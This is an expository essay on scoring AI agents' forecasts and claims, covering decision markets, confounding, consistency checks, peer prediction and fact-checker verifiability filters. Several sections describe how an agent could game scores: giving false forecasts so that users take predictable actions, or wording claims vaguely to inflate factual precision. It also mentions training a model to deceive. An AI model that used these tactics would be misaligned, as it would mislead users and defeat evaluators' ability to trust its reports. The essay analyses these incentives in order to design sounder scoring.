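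A benchmark can penalize unnecessary conditions if it has a list of the correct ones. ConditionalQA asks questions about policy documents, and some of the answers hold only under certain conditions. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) explains that ConditionalQA's condition-aware scores multiply the credit for an answer by an F1 score for its conditions. F1 combines the share of the model's conditions that are correct with the share of the correct conditions that the model gave. If an answer has one correct condition and a model lists it along with two wrong ones, F1 is 0.5 and the model gets half credit. There is no such list for an agent's report on new work, so a scorer would first have to establish which conditions were necessary.

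### Calibrated forecasts that mislead about causes

Even a conditional claim that is scored and well calibrated may be bad advice. Suppose 200 teams have timeout errors and an agent offers them all a patch that does nothing. Half the teams are careful and usually fix such errors anyway. The careful teams are also much more likely to apply patches.

| Errors stopped | Applied the patch | Did not apply it |
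| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful teams | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Careless teams | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| All teams | 83 of 100 | 27 of 100 |

An agent that says "83% if you apply the patch, 27% if you don't" is perfectly calibrated on both forecasts. Within each group, the errors stopped equally often with and without the patch, but a user would naturally conclude from the forecasts that the patch helps a lot. If all 200 teams applied it, the errors would stop for 110 of them, or 55%.

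Statisticians call this confounding, and their notation distinguishes the two quantities. P(stop | patch) is the chance that the errors stop given that a team is observed to have applied the patch, here 83%. P(stop | do(patch)) is the chance that they stop if someone makes the team apply it, here 55%. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

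Dynomight's main target is a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to make decisions with prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a probability. Hanson proposed running one market for each possible action, taking the action with the best forecast and refunding the bets on the others.

Dynomight asks readers to imagine two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders expect to learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, they should pay nearly $1 for a contract on it. They will collect $1 if B always lands heads. If it always lands tails, they will get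 a refund, because its price will fall below A's and it won't be flipped. Coin B therefore gets the higher price, although coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to pick now.

A user of the play-money site Manifold ran this as a market, and the price of coin B rose to about 90%. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, objects that the setup is artificial because real decisions rarely come with known odds and an announcement that settles the question for one option.

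Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the prices are misleading but attributes this to new information that arrives after traders set prices and before someone makes the decision. He recommends deciding immediately after the forecasts and letting people with the decision maker's information trade. Both measures would help with patches. An agent could restate its probabilities after its last test, just before the user decides. An agent that knew which teams were careful would give those teams 90% and the others 20%, with or without the patch.

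### When the forecast determines the action

Better timing and information don't help if the agent has a reason to lie. Suppose an agent knows that patch A has a 50% chance of working and patch B 25%, and that the user will apply whichever gets the higher forecast. If the agent is honest, the user applies A, and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it says that A has only a 20% chance, the user applies B, so the false forecast for A is never scored and the agent's expected score improves to 0.19.

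Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) tells this story with a logarithmic score and credits it to Othman and Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fix the problem for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. The incentive can be much stronger than in this example. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* points out that a forecaster rewarded by the Brier score would score best by recommending an action certain to end badly, because its outcome is perfectly predictable.

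Paying forecasters for improving on an earlier forecast, as many prediction markets do, doesn't solve the problem. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert thinks is worse, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

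An AI agent doesn't have to plan any of this. If training rewards low losses on the patches users apply, it will favor forecasts that steer users toward predictable patches. Hudson trained small models in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the forecasts influenced which action a simulated user took. The models became more accurate about the actions the user chose, but their accuracy across all actions improved early and then declined. The user's results stopped improving at about the same time.

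### Giving every action a chance

The known repair is to choose partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the decision maker give each action some probability π of being chosen, which can depend on the forecasts but can never be zero. After the outcome, the decision maker divides the score for the chosen action's forecast by that action's π. Before the choice, the agent's expected loss is

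Σ π × (1/π) × L = Σ L

where the sum runs over all the actions and L is the expected loss of the forecast for each one. The probabilities cancel, so the agent gains nothing by changing which action is likely. It does best by making every L as small as possible, which means being honest about every action.

Suppose the user applies the patch with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other patch 10% of the time. An honest agent's expected loss is now 0.25 for A plus 0.19 for B, or 0.44 in total. If the agent instead forecasts 20% for A, its expected loss on A rises to 0.34 and its total to 0.53. The user is then more likely to apply B than A, as before, but this no longer helps the agent.

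Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they think the assistant is unlikely to pick, unless it counts for correspondingly more when it is graded.

A scoring formula can reward honest conditional claims only if every action has some chance of being taken. Two agents that disagree only about what would follow from an action that nobody will ever take would get the same score for the same report, so no formula could reward both for honesty. Dynomight proves a similar result for markets that cancel all bets if the price ends up below a threshold.

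The repair makes scores very noisy. If B has a 10% chance of being applied, and the user applies it and it works, an honest agent's loss of 0.56 counts as 5.6. Measuring the agent's average loss on B to a given precision then takes about 17 times as many decisions as it would if the user always applied B. At a 1% chance, it takes about 174 times as many. If a decision maker pays experts by this formula, the most they could owe grows without limit as the smallest π approaches zero.

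The other drawback is that some actions must be deliberately worse. In the example, one user in ten gets a patch that is half as likely to work, which lowers the overall success rate from 50% to 47.5%. That may be tolerable for timeout errors, but not for a patch that might delete the database. The user also has to follow through when the worse choice comes up. Chen and colleagues consider a manager who must risk hiring the slower of two developers, and admit that this is "simply not credible behavior". If the agent expects the user to back out, it again has a reason to lie.

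In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight describes a version that forces the worse action on the user less often. The decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the bets are cancelled and the decision maker does whatever seems best, which can include following the forecasts. On 20, the bets count and a coin flip picks the action. If the choice is between two patches, the coin forces the worse one on the user in only 1 in 40 decisions. Each forecast has the same 1 in 40 chance of being scored whatever the agent says, so an ordinary Brier score is enough. However, 95% of decisions produce no score.

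A user who can test both patches on copies of the system can score both forecasts and still apply the better patch. This is easier to do for coding agents than for most other agents, although a copy may not reproduce errors that appear only under real traffic.

Dividing by π also assumes that the agent's only incentive is its score. If its training also rewarded patches that users accepted, it would still have an incentive to exaggerate. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision. But Chen and colleagues describe this approach as covering only events that the decision doesn't affect, such as next month's traffic. That would exclude whether a patch works, which depends on someone applying it.

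### Incentives without randomness

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose giving the expert a share of the result. An agent rewarded in proportion to how good the user's outcome is wants the user to apply the best patch. If the agent can also buy more shares at a range of rising prices, the number it buys shows how good an outcome it expects.

They prove that no such rule can elicit more than the best action and its expected value to the user without spoiling the recommendation. For a patch that either works or fails, the expected value amounts to the probability of success. But if the patch might also lose data, the rule can't separately reward an honest estimate of that risk. The user also has to put a value on every outcome in advance.

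Hudson proposes instead that two or more agents forecast the outcome of every action, and that each be scored by how much it beats the others on the action taken. Steering the user toward a predictable action then no longer raises an agent's score, because its competitors can forecast that action more easily too. Suppose one agent lies and says 20% for patch A, another honestly says 50%, and the user goes by the higher forecast for each patch. The user still applies A, and the lying agent does worse than its competitor by an expected 0.09.

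In Hudson's artificial environment, models trained this way kept becoming more accurate, and the user's results kept improving. The method's main proofs assume all the agents know the true probabilities. Real agents might be copies of one model with the same mistaken beliefs. If they all gave the same wrong forecast, each would score zero, the same score they would get if they were all right.

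## Distant and unfalsifiable claims

An agent helping a company choose a database says there is a 90% chance that the database will handle the company's traffic without a redesign through 2036. Anyone can score this claim in 2037, but by then the company will have used the database for ten years, and the agent will probably be out of service. If the agent had instead said that the database would "eventually" need a redesign, a redesign would make the claim true, but no number of years without one would make it false.

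The claim about 2036 is distant but falsifiable, so a scorer can look for something to measure sooner in place of the 2036 outcome. The claim with "eventually" is unfalsifiable because it has no deadline, and it can't be scored unless it is changed.

The evidence needed to score a distant claim can also be lost before the claim can be checked. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a grantmaker's review of old forecasts, cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

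### Milestones

The most direct substitute for a distant outcome is an earlier event that bears on it. The company could check after a year whether the database still runs queries quickly. Suppose that 95% of databases that will last until 2036 pass this check, but so do 80% of those that won't. If someone initially gives the database a 50% chance of lasting, a pass raises that chance to only 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. An easy milestone can therefore give early warning of failure but does little to confirm success.

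Milestones can also test forecasters, on the theory that people who are right about the near future deserve more trust about the far future. In 2022, a tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including experts on these threats and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw.

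The result means only that the more accurate participants didn't lean toward high or low estimates of risk. Short-term skill might still help with long-term questions, since nobody knows yet who is right about those. The differences in accuracy were also small, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best group and the worst.

The choice of milestones can determine which group looks more accurate. On four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 10%. But the experts were further off on the 2024 cost of green hydrogen. They expected $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

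Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A good record on such milestones may mainly show that a forecaster expects things to stay the same, so it helps little in judging forecasts of upheaval.

### Consistency

A scorer can check an agent's forecasts for contradictions on the day the agent makes them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions separately and checked whether the answers were consistent.

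Suppose a model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, and one of them must win. A bettor could sell someone who believed these numbers two tickets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican does. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 whoever wins, and keeps 20 cents, a riskless profit that traders call arbitrage.

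Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market with a logarithmic pricing rule. In this market, moving an event's probability from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The bettor's best plan in the election example is to move both candidates from 60% to 50%. The profit is then

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.18 + 0.22 = 0.04

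whichever candidate wins. The study counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check, which is what a bettor could make from forecasts of 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they would yield almost 0.06.

The researchers ran ten checks on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. One set of questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other from news articles. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

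| Check | What should hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no likelier than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits that P and Q set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
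| And/or | P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P × "Q if P" = "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P × "Q if P" × "R if P and Q" = "P, Q and R" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P = the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks did best, possibly because they are harder to pass without reasoning about the question. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but it fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

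Much of the relationship between the combined result of the ten checks and the models' Brier scores may exist because better models do better at everything. The combined result had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier scores, and the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations not far below that, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. All of the models date from 2024, and the analysis left out any forecaster that did worse than chance.

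Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model's forecasts more consistent would make them more accurate. They asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent ones that a bettor exploiting their inconsistencies would have moved them to. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

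Forecasts can be consistent and still badly wrong. Suppose the database has a 5% chance of lasting until 2036. An agent that assigns 95% to lasting and 5% to not lasting passes the negation check, but its expected Brier score on each claim is 0.86. An agent that assigns 5% and 85% fails the check, yet its expected scores are 0.05 and 0.06. Consistency checks can expose some bad forecasts years before the questions resolve, which is why the study includes 3,000 of them on questions about 2028, but passing them is weak evidence that a forecast is good.

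### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and score each person by how close they come to another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to match the other group's median is to work hard too.

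Forecasters could also all give the same answer without putting in any effort. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modeling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and none of them can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, they have to do it too in order to win.

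To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast quantities such as oil prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another, the reciprocal group, for coming closest to the estimates of a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. On the main measure, the accuracy and reciprocal groups did about equally well, with median errors 0.53 and 0.52 standard deviations below the control group's average. The control group's median error was 0.34 below that average. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the accuracy group.

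*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants were predicting a panel more skilled than themselves, which gave them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting equally skilled people would have. The result may therefore not apply to similar AI agents scoring one another.

Reciprocal scoring measures what a forecaster thinks the others will say, so it can't detect a mistake they all share. If both groups give 70% to an event whose real chance is 20%, everyone gets a perfect reciprocal score and an expected Brier score of 0.41. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the others won't find. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But fifty copies of a model using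 the same search tool wouldn't search independently, so they might all miss it. Friends on different teams can also agree on their answers beforehand.

Peer prediction rewards an answer for being informative about other answers, instead of for matching them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model was to give its answer, before and after seeing the answer under evaluation. The score is

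ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If the probability rises from 20% to 60%, the score is ln 3, or 1.10. If it falls from 20% to 10%, the score is −0.69. A vague answer usually scores few points because it gives the expert little information.

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the expert used in the scoring was about 60 times smaller than the model itself. Retraining on grades from a much larger model that judged the answers directly worked less well.

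These were exam-style questions, and the researchers used the known answers only to check the results. The method hasn't yet been shown to work for distant forecasts. Its scores rank answers against each other, so they don't measure whether an agent's 80% claims come true 80% of the time. The researchers prove that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models start from the same beliefs, and approximately one in a large and varied group, but the proofs don't cover models that collude. The formula also doesn't penalize shared errors. If several models have learned the same false date, each one's answer is still good evidence of what the others will say.

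### Scoring old forecasts

Researchers who don't want to wait for real outcomes can score forecasts made decades ago. Some are easy to score, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Others are harder. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 included no standard for "reliable".

In *futurist predictions*, the blogger Luu graded eleven forecasters, eight of them from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Six received no percentage: three had been too vague about the events or their timing, two had mostly made predictions about dates that hadn't yet arrived, and one had too few predictions. The other five scored 3%, 7%, 10%, 50% and 100%, so an average of the scores would cover fewer than half of the group.

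The 7% is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's score, but admirers credit him with 86% on the same list of predictions. They counted 115 of the 147 as correct and another 12, which were off by a year or two, as "essentially correct". Without those 12 the figure would still be 78%, so most of the gap comes from how the graders judged individual predictions.

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked 34 volunteers to rate 105 of his statements, using their intuition where his words were ambiguous. Slashdot reported that 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Kurzweil's success rate is 12% if only "true" counts, 24% if "weakly true" also counts, and 26% if the undecided ratings are then left out. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, and three of the 105, or 3%, rounded to "true".

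*the track record of futurists seems fine*, by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, is more favorable to three science fiction writers. It credits Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke with getting about half of their predictions right and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Luu objects that these figures leave out near misses as well as ambiguous predictions, even though near misses are wrong. For example, a writer might make 100 predictions, of which 30 are right, 30 plainly wrong, 20 near misses and 20 ambiguous. The writer's accuracy is 50% if the near misses and ambiguous predictions are both left out, but 37.5% if only the ambiguous ones are.

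A scorer can also distort the result by forcing every forecast into one form. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated each of more than 400 old forecasts as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

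In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations for the rest of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight experts later rated about 45% of them as accurate. The experts agreed most on plain items, such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least on ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

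Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They were hugely overconfident if they meant that at least 90 of the 100 innovations would happen, but less so if they meant that at least 90 had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90% each. Muehlhauser favors the harsher reading because of a second list in the book, whose items Kahn and Wiener called "less likely" and put at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range reaches 83%, so every item on the main list should have been above 83%.

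### Claims that nothing could count against

Some of the predictions that Luu declined to grade could not be scored no matter how long anyone waited. One said that people "may well" use computers to their fullest to foster creativity, and graders for the study of science fiction writers had marked it "unambiguously right". The prediction would have been just as true if nobody had used computers that way. **"X could happen"** has the same defect, at least when it is about the future of the world. In software, it can be a checkable claim about what is possible. "This function could return an empty list" is false if someone proves that the function never does. Most other uses can be fixed by adding a probability and a date.

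**"X will happen eventually"** can come true but never false. Adding a date turns it into an ordinary forecast, though perhaps a distant one.

**"This may contribute to X"** is hard to falsify because of both "may" and "contribute to". Suppose an agent says that a code change "may contribute to faster response times". If responses get faster, the change might have helped, and if they get slower, they might have been slower still without it. Even a test showing that the change made no difference wouldn't contradict the claim, because the agent said only "may". A checkable version would compare two copies of the system, one with the change and one without: "There is an 80% chance that the median response in the replay test will be at least 5% faster with this change than without it."

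**Claims about inner states**, such as "I thought hard about this" or "I'm uneasy about this design", are harder to repair. An agent's log may show that it ran three tests, but not that it was uneasy. Researchers could look for a pattern inside the model that correlates with reports of unease, but they would have to assume that the pattern amounts to unease. Whether such claims are unfalsifiable in principle or only untestable with present methods is an open question. Scoring calibration doesn't require an answer. When an agent says it is 80% confident that a patch works, the scorer compares the 80% with whether the patch works, and doesn't need to know whether the agent feels confident.

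**Reinterpretation after the fact** can protect even a plainly worded claim. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. According to Luu, Ehrlich later extended the period to include the 1980s, and later still denied having made predictions at all. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029. Admirers of Buckminster Fuller have stretched his prediction of a system for accounting for wealth in terms of energy to cover Bitcoin, because mining it uses energy. A scorer can guard against all of these changes by keeping and scoring the original wording.

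### Popper's criterion

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans can prove it. A single example can prove a claim that something exists, such as "white ravens exist", but no failed search can refute it. "The database will eventually need a redesign" is a claim of this second kind, because it means only that there is some future time when the redesign will be necessary.

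Taken literally, the criterion would also exclude every forecast with a probability strictly between 0% and 100%. If a perfectly calibrated agent made ten independent claims at 90%, all ten would fail only once in ten billion times, but because this could happen, ten failures wouldn't strictly refute the forecasts. Popper recognized the problem and suggested that scientists treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations, which requires them to choose a cutoff that can't be derived from logic.

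The other standard difficulty, raised by the physicist Pierre Duhem and later extended by the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that a hypothesis implies an observation only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work. If the observation doesn't occur, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. They later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unknown planet, Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

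An agent whose patch fails can likewise blame the test server, and may be right. Popper would accept a new assumption only if it made the theory more testable. The Neptune assumption met this standard because astronomers could use it to work out where to point their telescopes. "The server must have been overloaded" meets it if the server logs its load.

A claim can be scored without meeting Popper's full standard, as long as it is resolvable and could turn out either way. If it has a probability attached, each outcome provides a definite amount of evidence, even if it refutes nothing. Suppose one agent assigns 90% to each of ten independent claims, another assigns 50% to each of the same claims, and five come true. That exact set of outcomes had a probability of 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000006, under the first agent's forecasts and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, under the second's. The evidence therefore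 favors the second agent's forecasts by about 165 to 1. Auxiliary assumptions, like other provisos, belong in the claim from the start.

### Warnings and value judgements

Some unfalsifiable statements are worth making. "Back up the data first, because this script could delete customer records" is good advice even if the chance of deletion is only 1%. If recovering the records would take 300 hours, the expected loss is three hours, while a backup might take ten minutes. The script will usually run without trouble, but counting each of those runs as a failed forecast would teach agents not to warn people. A warning can also prevent the harm it describes by persuading the user to fix the script. A scorer could test an agent's judgment by running many scripts on copies of the data and comparing how often records disappear in the scripts it warned about and in the rest.

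Kahn and Wiener's book also contains scenarios they called "surprise-free projections", which continue existing trends. They explained that when a thousand things could happen, even the most likely one might have a probability well under 1%, so Muehlhauser doesn't grade these projections as predictions.

Value judgements, such as "readability matters more than speed here", don't forecast anything, so no later event will settle them. Users can still ask for reasons and disagree. Many judgements also have a factual part that a scorer can separate. If an agent calls one database "better" because it is faster, the scorer can test the speed, and the user can decide how much speed matters.

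## How unscored statements can raise a score

A scorer has to leave out value judgements and unfalsifiable claims. The speaker's score is then an average over the remaining statements, so it can rise if the weakest statements are left out. This effect is easiest to see in automatic fact-checkers, which researchers use to measure how accurate long answers are.

### From an answer to a percentage

Suppose a user asks a model about the Haymarket riot, and it replies, "The riot took place in Chicago on May 4, 1886. Police had killed two strikers the day before. The riot was a significant event for the labor movement. Would you like to hear about the trial?" Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, describe a fact-checker that would process this answer in five steps:

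1. A language model splits the answer into separate statements, such as "The riot took place in Chicago".
2. It labels each statement by type and keeps only those that someone could check. This step is the verifiability filter, and it removes the question at the end.
3. It rewrites each remaining statement to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "the day before" with "on May 3, 1886". It then searches the web for evidence, refining its search terms over five rounds.
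4. It marks each statement as supported, unsupported or undecidable.
5. The researchers calculate the share of checked statements that the evidence supports, called factual precision, and average it over all the answers.

Historians' sources differ on how many strikers died. Suppose the checker finds support for the city and the date but not for "two", and the filter removes the sentence about significance. Precision is then two out of three, or 67%. If the model had written that police "had behaved brutally the day before" instead of giving a number, the filter could have removed that sentence too, and precision would have been 100%.

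### What the filter removes

Fact-checkers need to filter out some statements. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a checker without a filter may treat examples and hypotheticals as factual claims and penalize models unfairly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) contrasts a stated figure for Tesla's quarterly revenue, which anyone can look up, with "Tesla is very successful". No search could settle the second statement, so a verdict on it would mostly reflect the judge's idea of success.

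*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) prints the full instructions for a filter taken from *FactBench*. Under these instructions, a verifiable claim "avoids vague terms and clearly identifies all entities and references". Words such as "significant" and "suitable" disqualify a claim unless it defines them in measurable terms. Claims with an explicit condition pass, but "speculative statements about the future lacking a conditional framework" do not.

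The rule about the future is also reasonable, because a checker that searched the web today for evidence that a migration will finish on Friday would find none and might mark an honest forecast as unsupported. If the claim states a condition, a judge can at least consider whether the result would plausibly follow from it.

But a claim that passes this filter isn't necessarily resolvable. The instructions approve, for example, the claim that gold "could drop" in price if nobody wanted gold jewelry any more. That condition will probably never be met, and even if it were and the price didn't drop, the word "could" would keep the claim from being false. On a literal reading, the filter would also reject the forecast that all 200 tables will match by 17:00 UTC on Friday, which is easy to score once Friday has passed. An agent could get that forecast through the filter by adding "if nothing unexpected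 happens", which would make it harder to score.

People also sometimes disagree with a filter about whether statements of ordinary fact can be checked. Two annotators reviewed each of 4,467 statements that the *FactBench* checker had extracted as verifiable, and they agreed that 83% could be checked and made sense on their own.

What happens to a vague claim also depends on how researchers use the filter. Liu and Wang use it in training, where a response gets a reward of −1 if fewer than 70% of its claims pass. This penalizes a response made up of vague claims but tolerates an occasional one. If an evaluation only discards the claims that fail the filter, vague claims don't lower the score.

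### When a vague wrong answer is not an error

Evaluations of short answers can have a similar gap. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how well language models detect hallucinations in other models' answers. One of their prompts includes the line "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." Under this rule, an answer is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference answer or itself, or includes a specific detail that is false. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Lyon" would count as a hallucination, but "I am not sure" and "One of the country's older cities" would not.

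The rule separates inventing facts from being unhelpful. A false answer of "Lyon" could lead someone to book the wrong train, whereas they would know to ask again after hearing "one of the older cities". The judge's prompt also includes an instruction not to penalize true details missing from the reference answer.

Valjakka and colleagues compared the judges' labels with human labels for 900 answers. With a stricter prompt, which counted anything the reference didn't support as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers from one small model, Llama 3 8B. With the new prompt it wrongly flagged 20, though it missed 13 hallucinations instead of one. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags fell less, from 27 to 17.

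These results weakly support the rule about vagueness. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the judges no longer penalizing true details. The human annotators had also been told not to count vague answers as hallucinations, so their agreement with the judges is evidence that the judges applied the definition but doesn't test whether the definition is good.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If it guesses, it gets 70 right and hallucinates 30 times on average. If it answers those 40 vaguely, it gets 60 right and never hallucinates. Vague answers may well be better for users who would act on a wrong answer, but anyone who sees only the hallucination rate can't tell that the model answered fewer questions.

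*HalluLens* (2025), by contrast, counts unverifiable claims as hallucinations in its test of long answers. Vagueness then brings no benefit, but a true claim can count as a hallucination if the checker doesn't find the evidence. The test uses only Wikipedia as a source, and its search failed to retrieve the most relevant passage even for "Human hair is made of keratin".

### Ten claims, four ways

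Suppose an answer contains ten specific claims. Six have a 95% chance of being right and four have a 50% chance, and the checker makes no mistakes. On average, 5.7 of the first six and two of the other four will be right, so the expected precision is 77%. The model could instead word the four uncertain claims vaguely, or replace them with generic truths that have a 99% chance of being right, such as "Chicago is a large city".

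| The four uncertain claims | Claims checked | Expected number supported | Expected precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated specifically | 10 | 7.7 | 77% |
| Vague, and removed by the filter | 6 | 5.7 | 95% |
| Vague, but marked undecidable by the judge | 10 | 5.7 | 57% |
| Replaced by generic truths | 10 | 9.66 | 96.6% |

The model has the same knowledge in both rows, but its answer in the second row gives the user less information and has a precision 18 points higher. Removing a claim raises the expected precision whenever the claim is less likely to be right than the others are on average. Making a claim too vague to score can therefore raise expected precision even when the claim is fairly safe, such as one that is 90% likely to be right when the others average 95%.

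The third row has the lowest precision, although its wording could be the same as in the second. The two rows differ in the stage at which the vague claims drop out. *FactBench* has a real example. On its hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B had a precision of 68.6%, slightly below the 70.1% of the smaller Llama 3.1 70B. The larger model had a smaller share of unsupported statements but more undecidable ones, mainly because it used adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known" more often. These statements passed the filter, but the judge couldn't settle them.

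Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also calculate a hallucination score, which counts an undecidable statement half as much as an unsupported one. Replacing a specific claim that has a 50% chance of being supported with an undecidable one doesn't change this score on average, because the specific claim would have been unsupported half the time. If the chance is below 50%, the replacement still improves the score on average.

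### Counting the supported claims

One safeguard is to count supported claims as well as calculate precision. As *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) explains, a checker called SAFE introduced a target number of supported facts, K, that an answer needs for full recall. Researchers often combine precision and recall into an F1 score, which is low if either is low.

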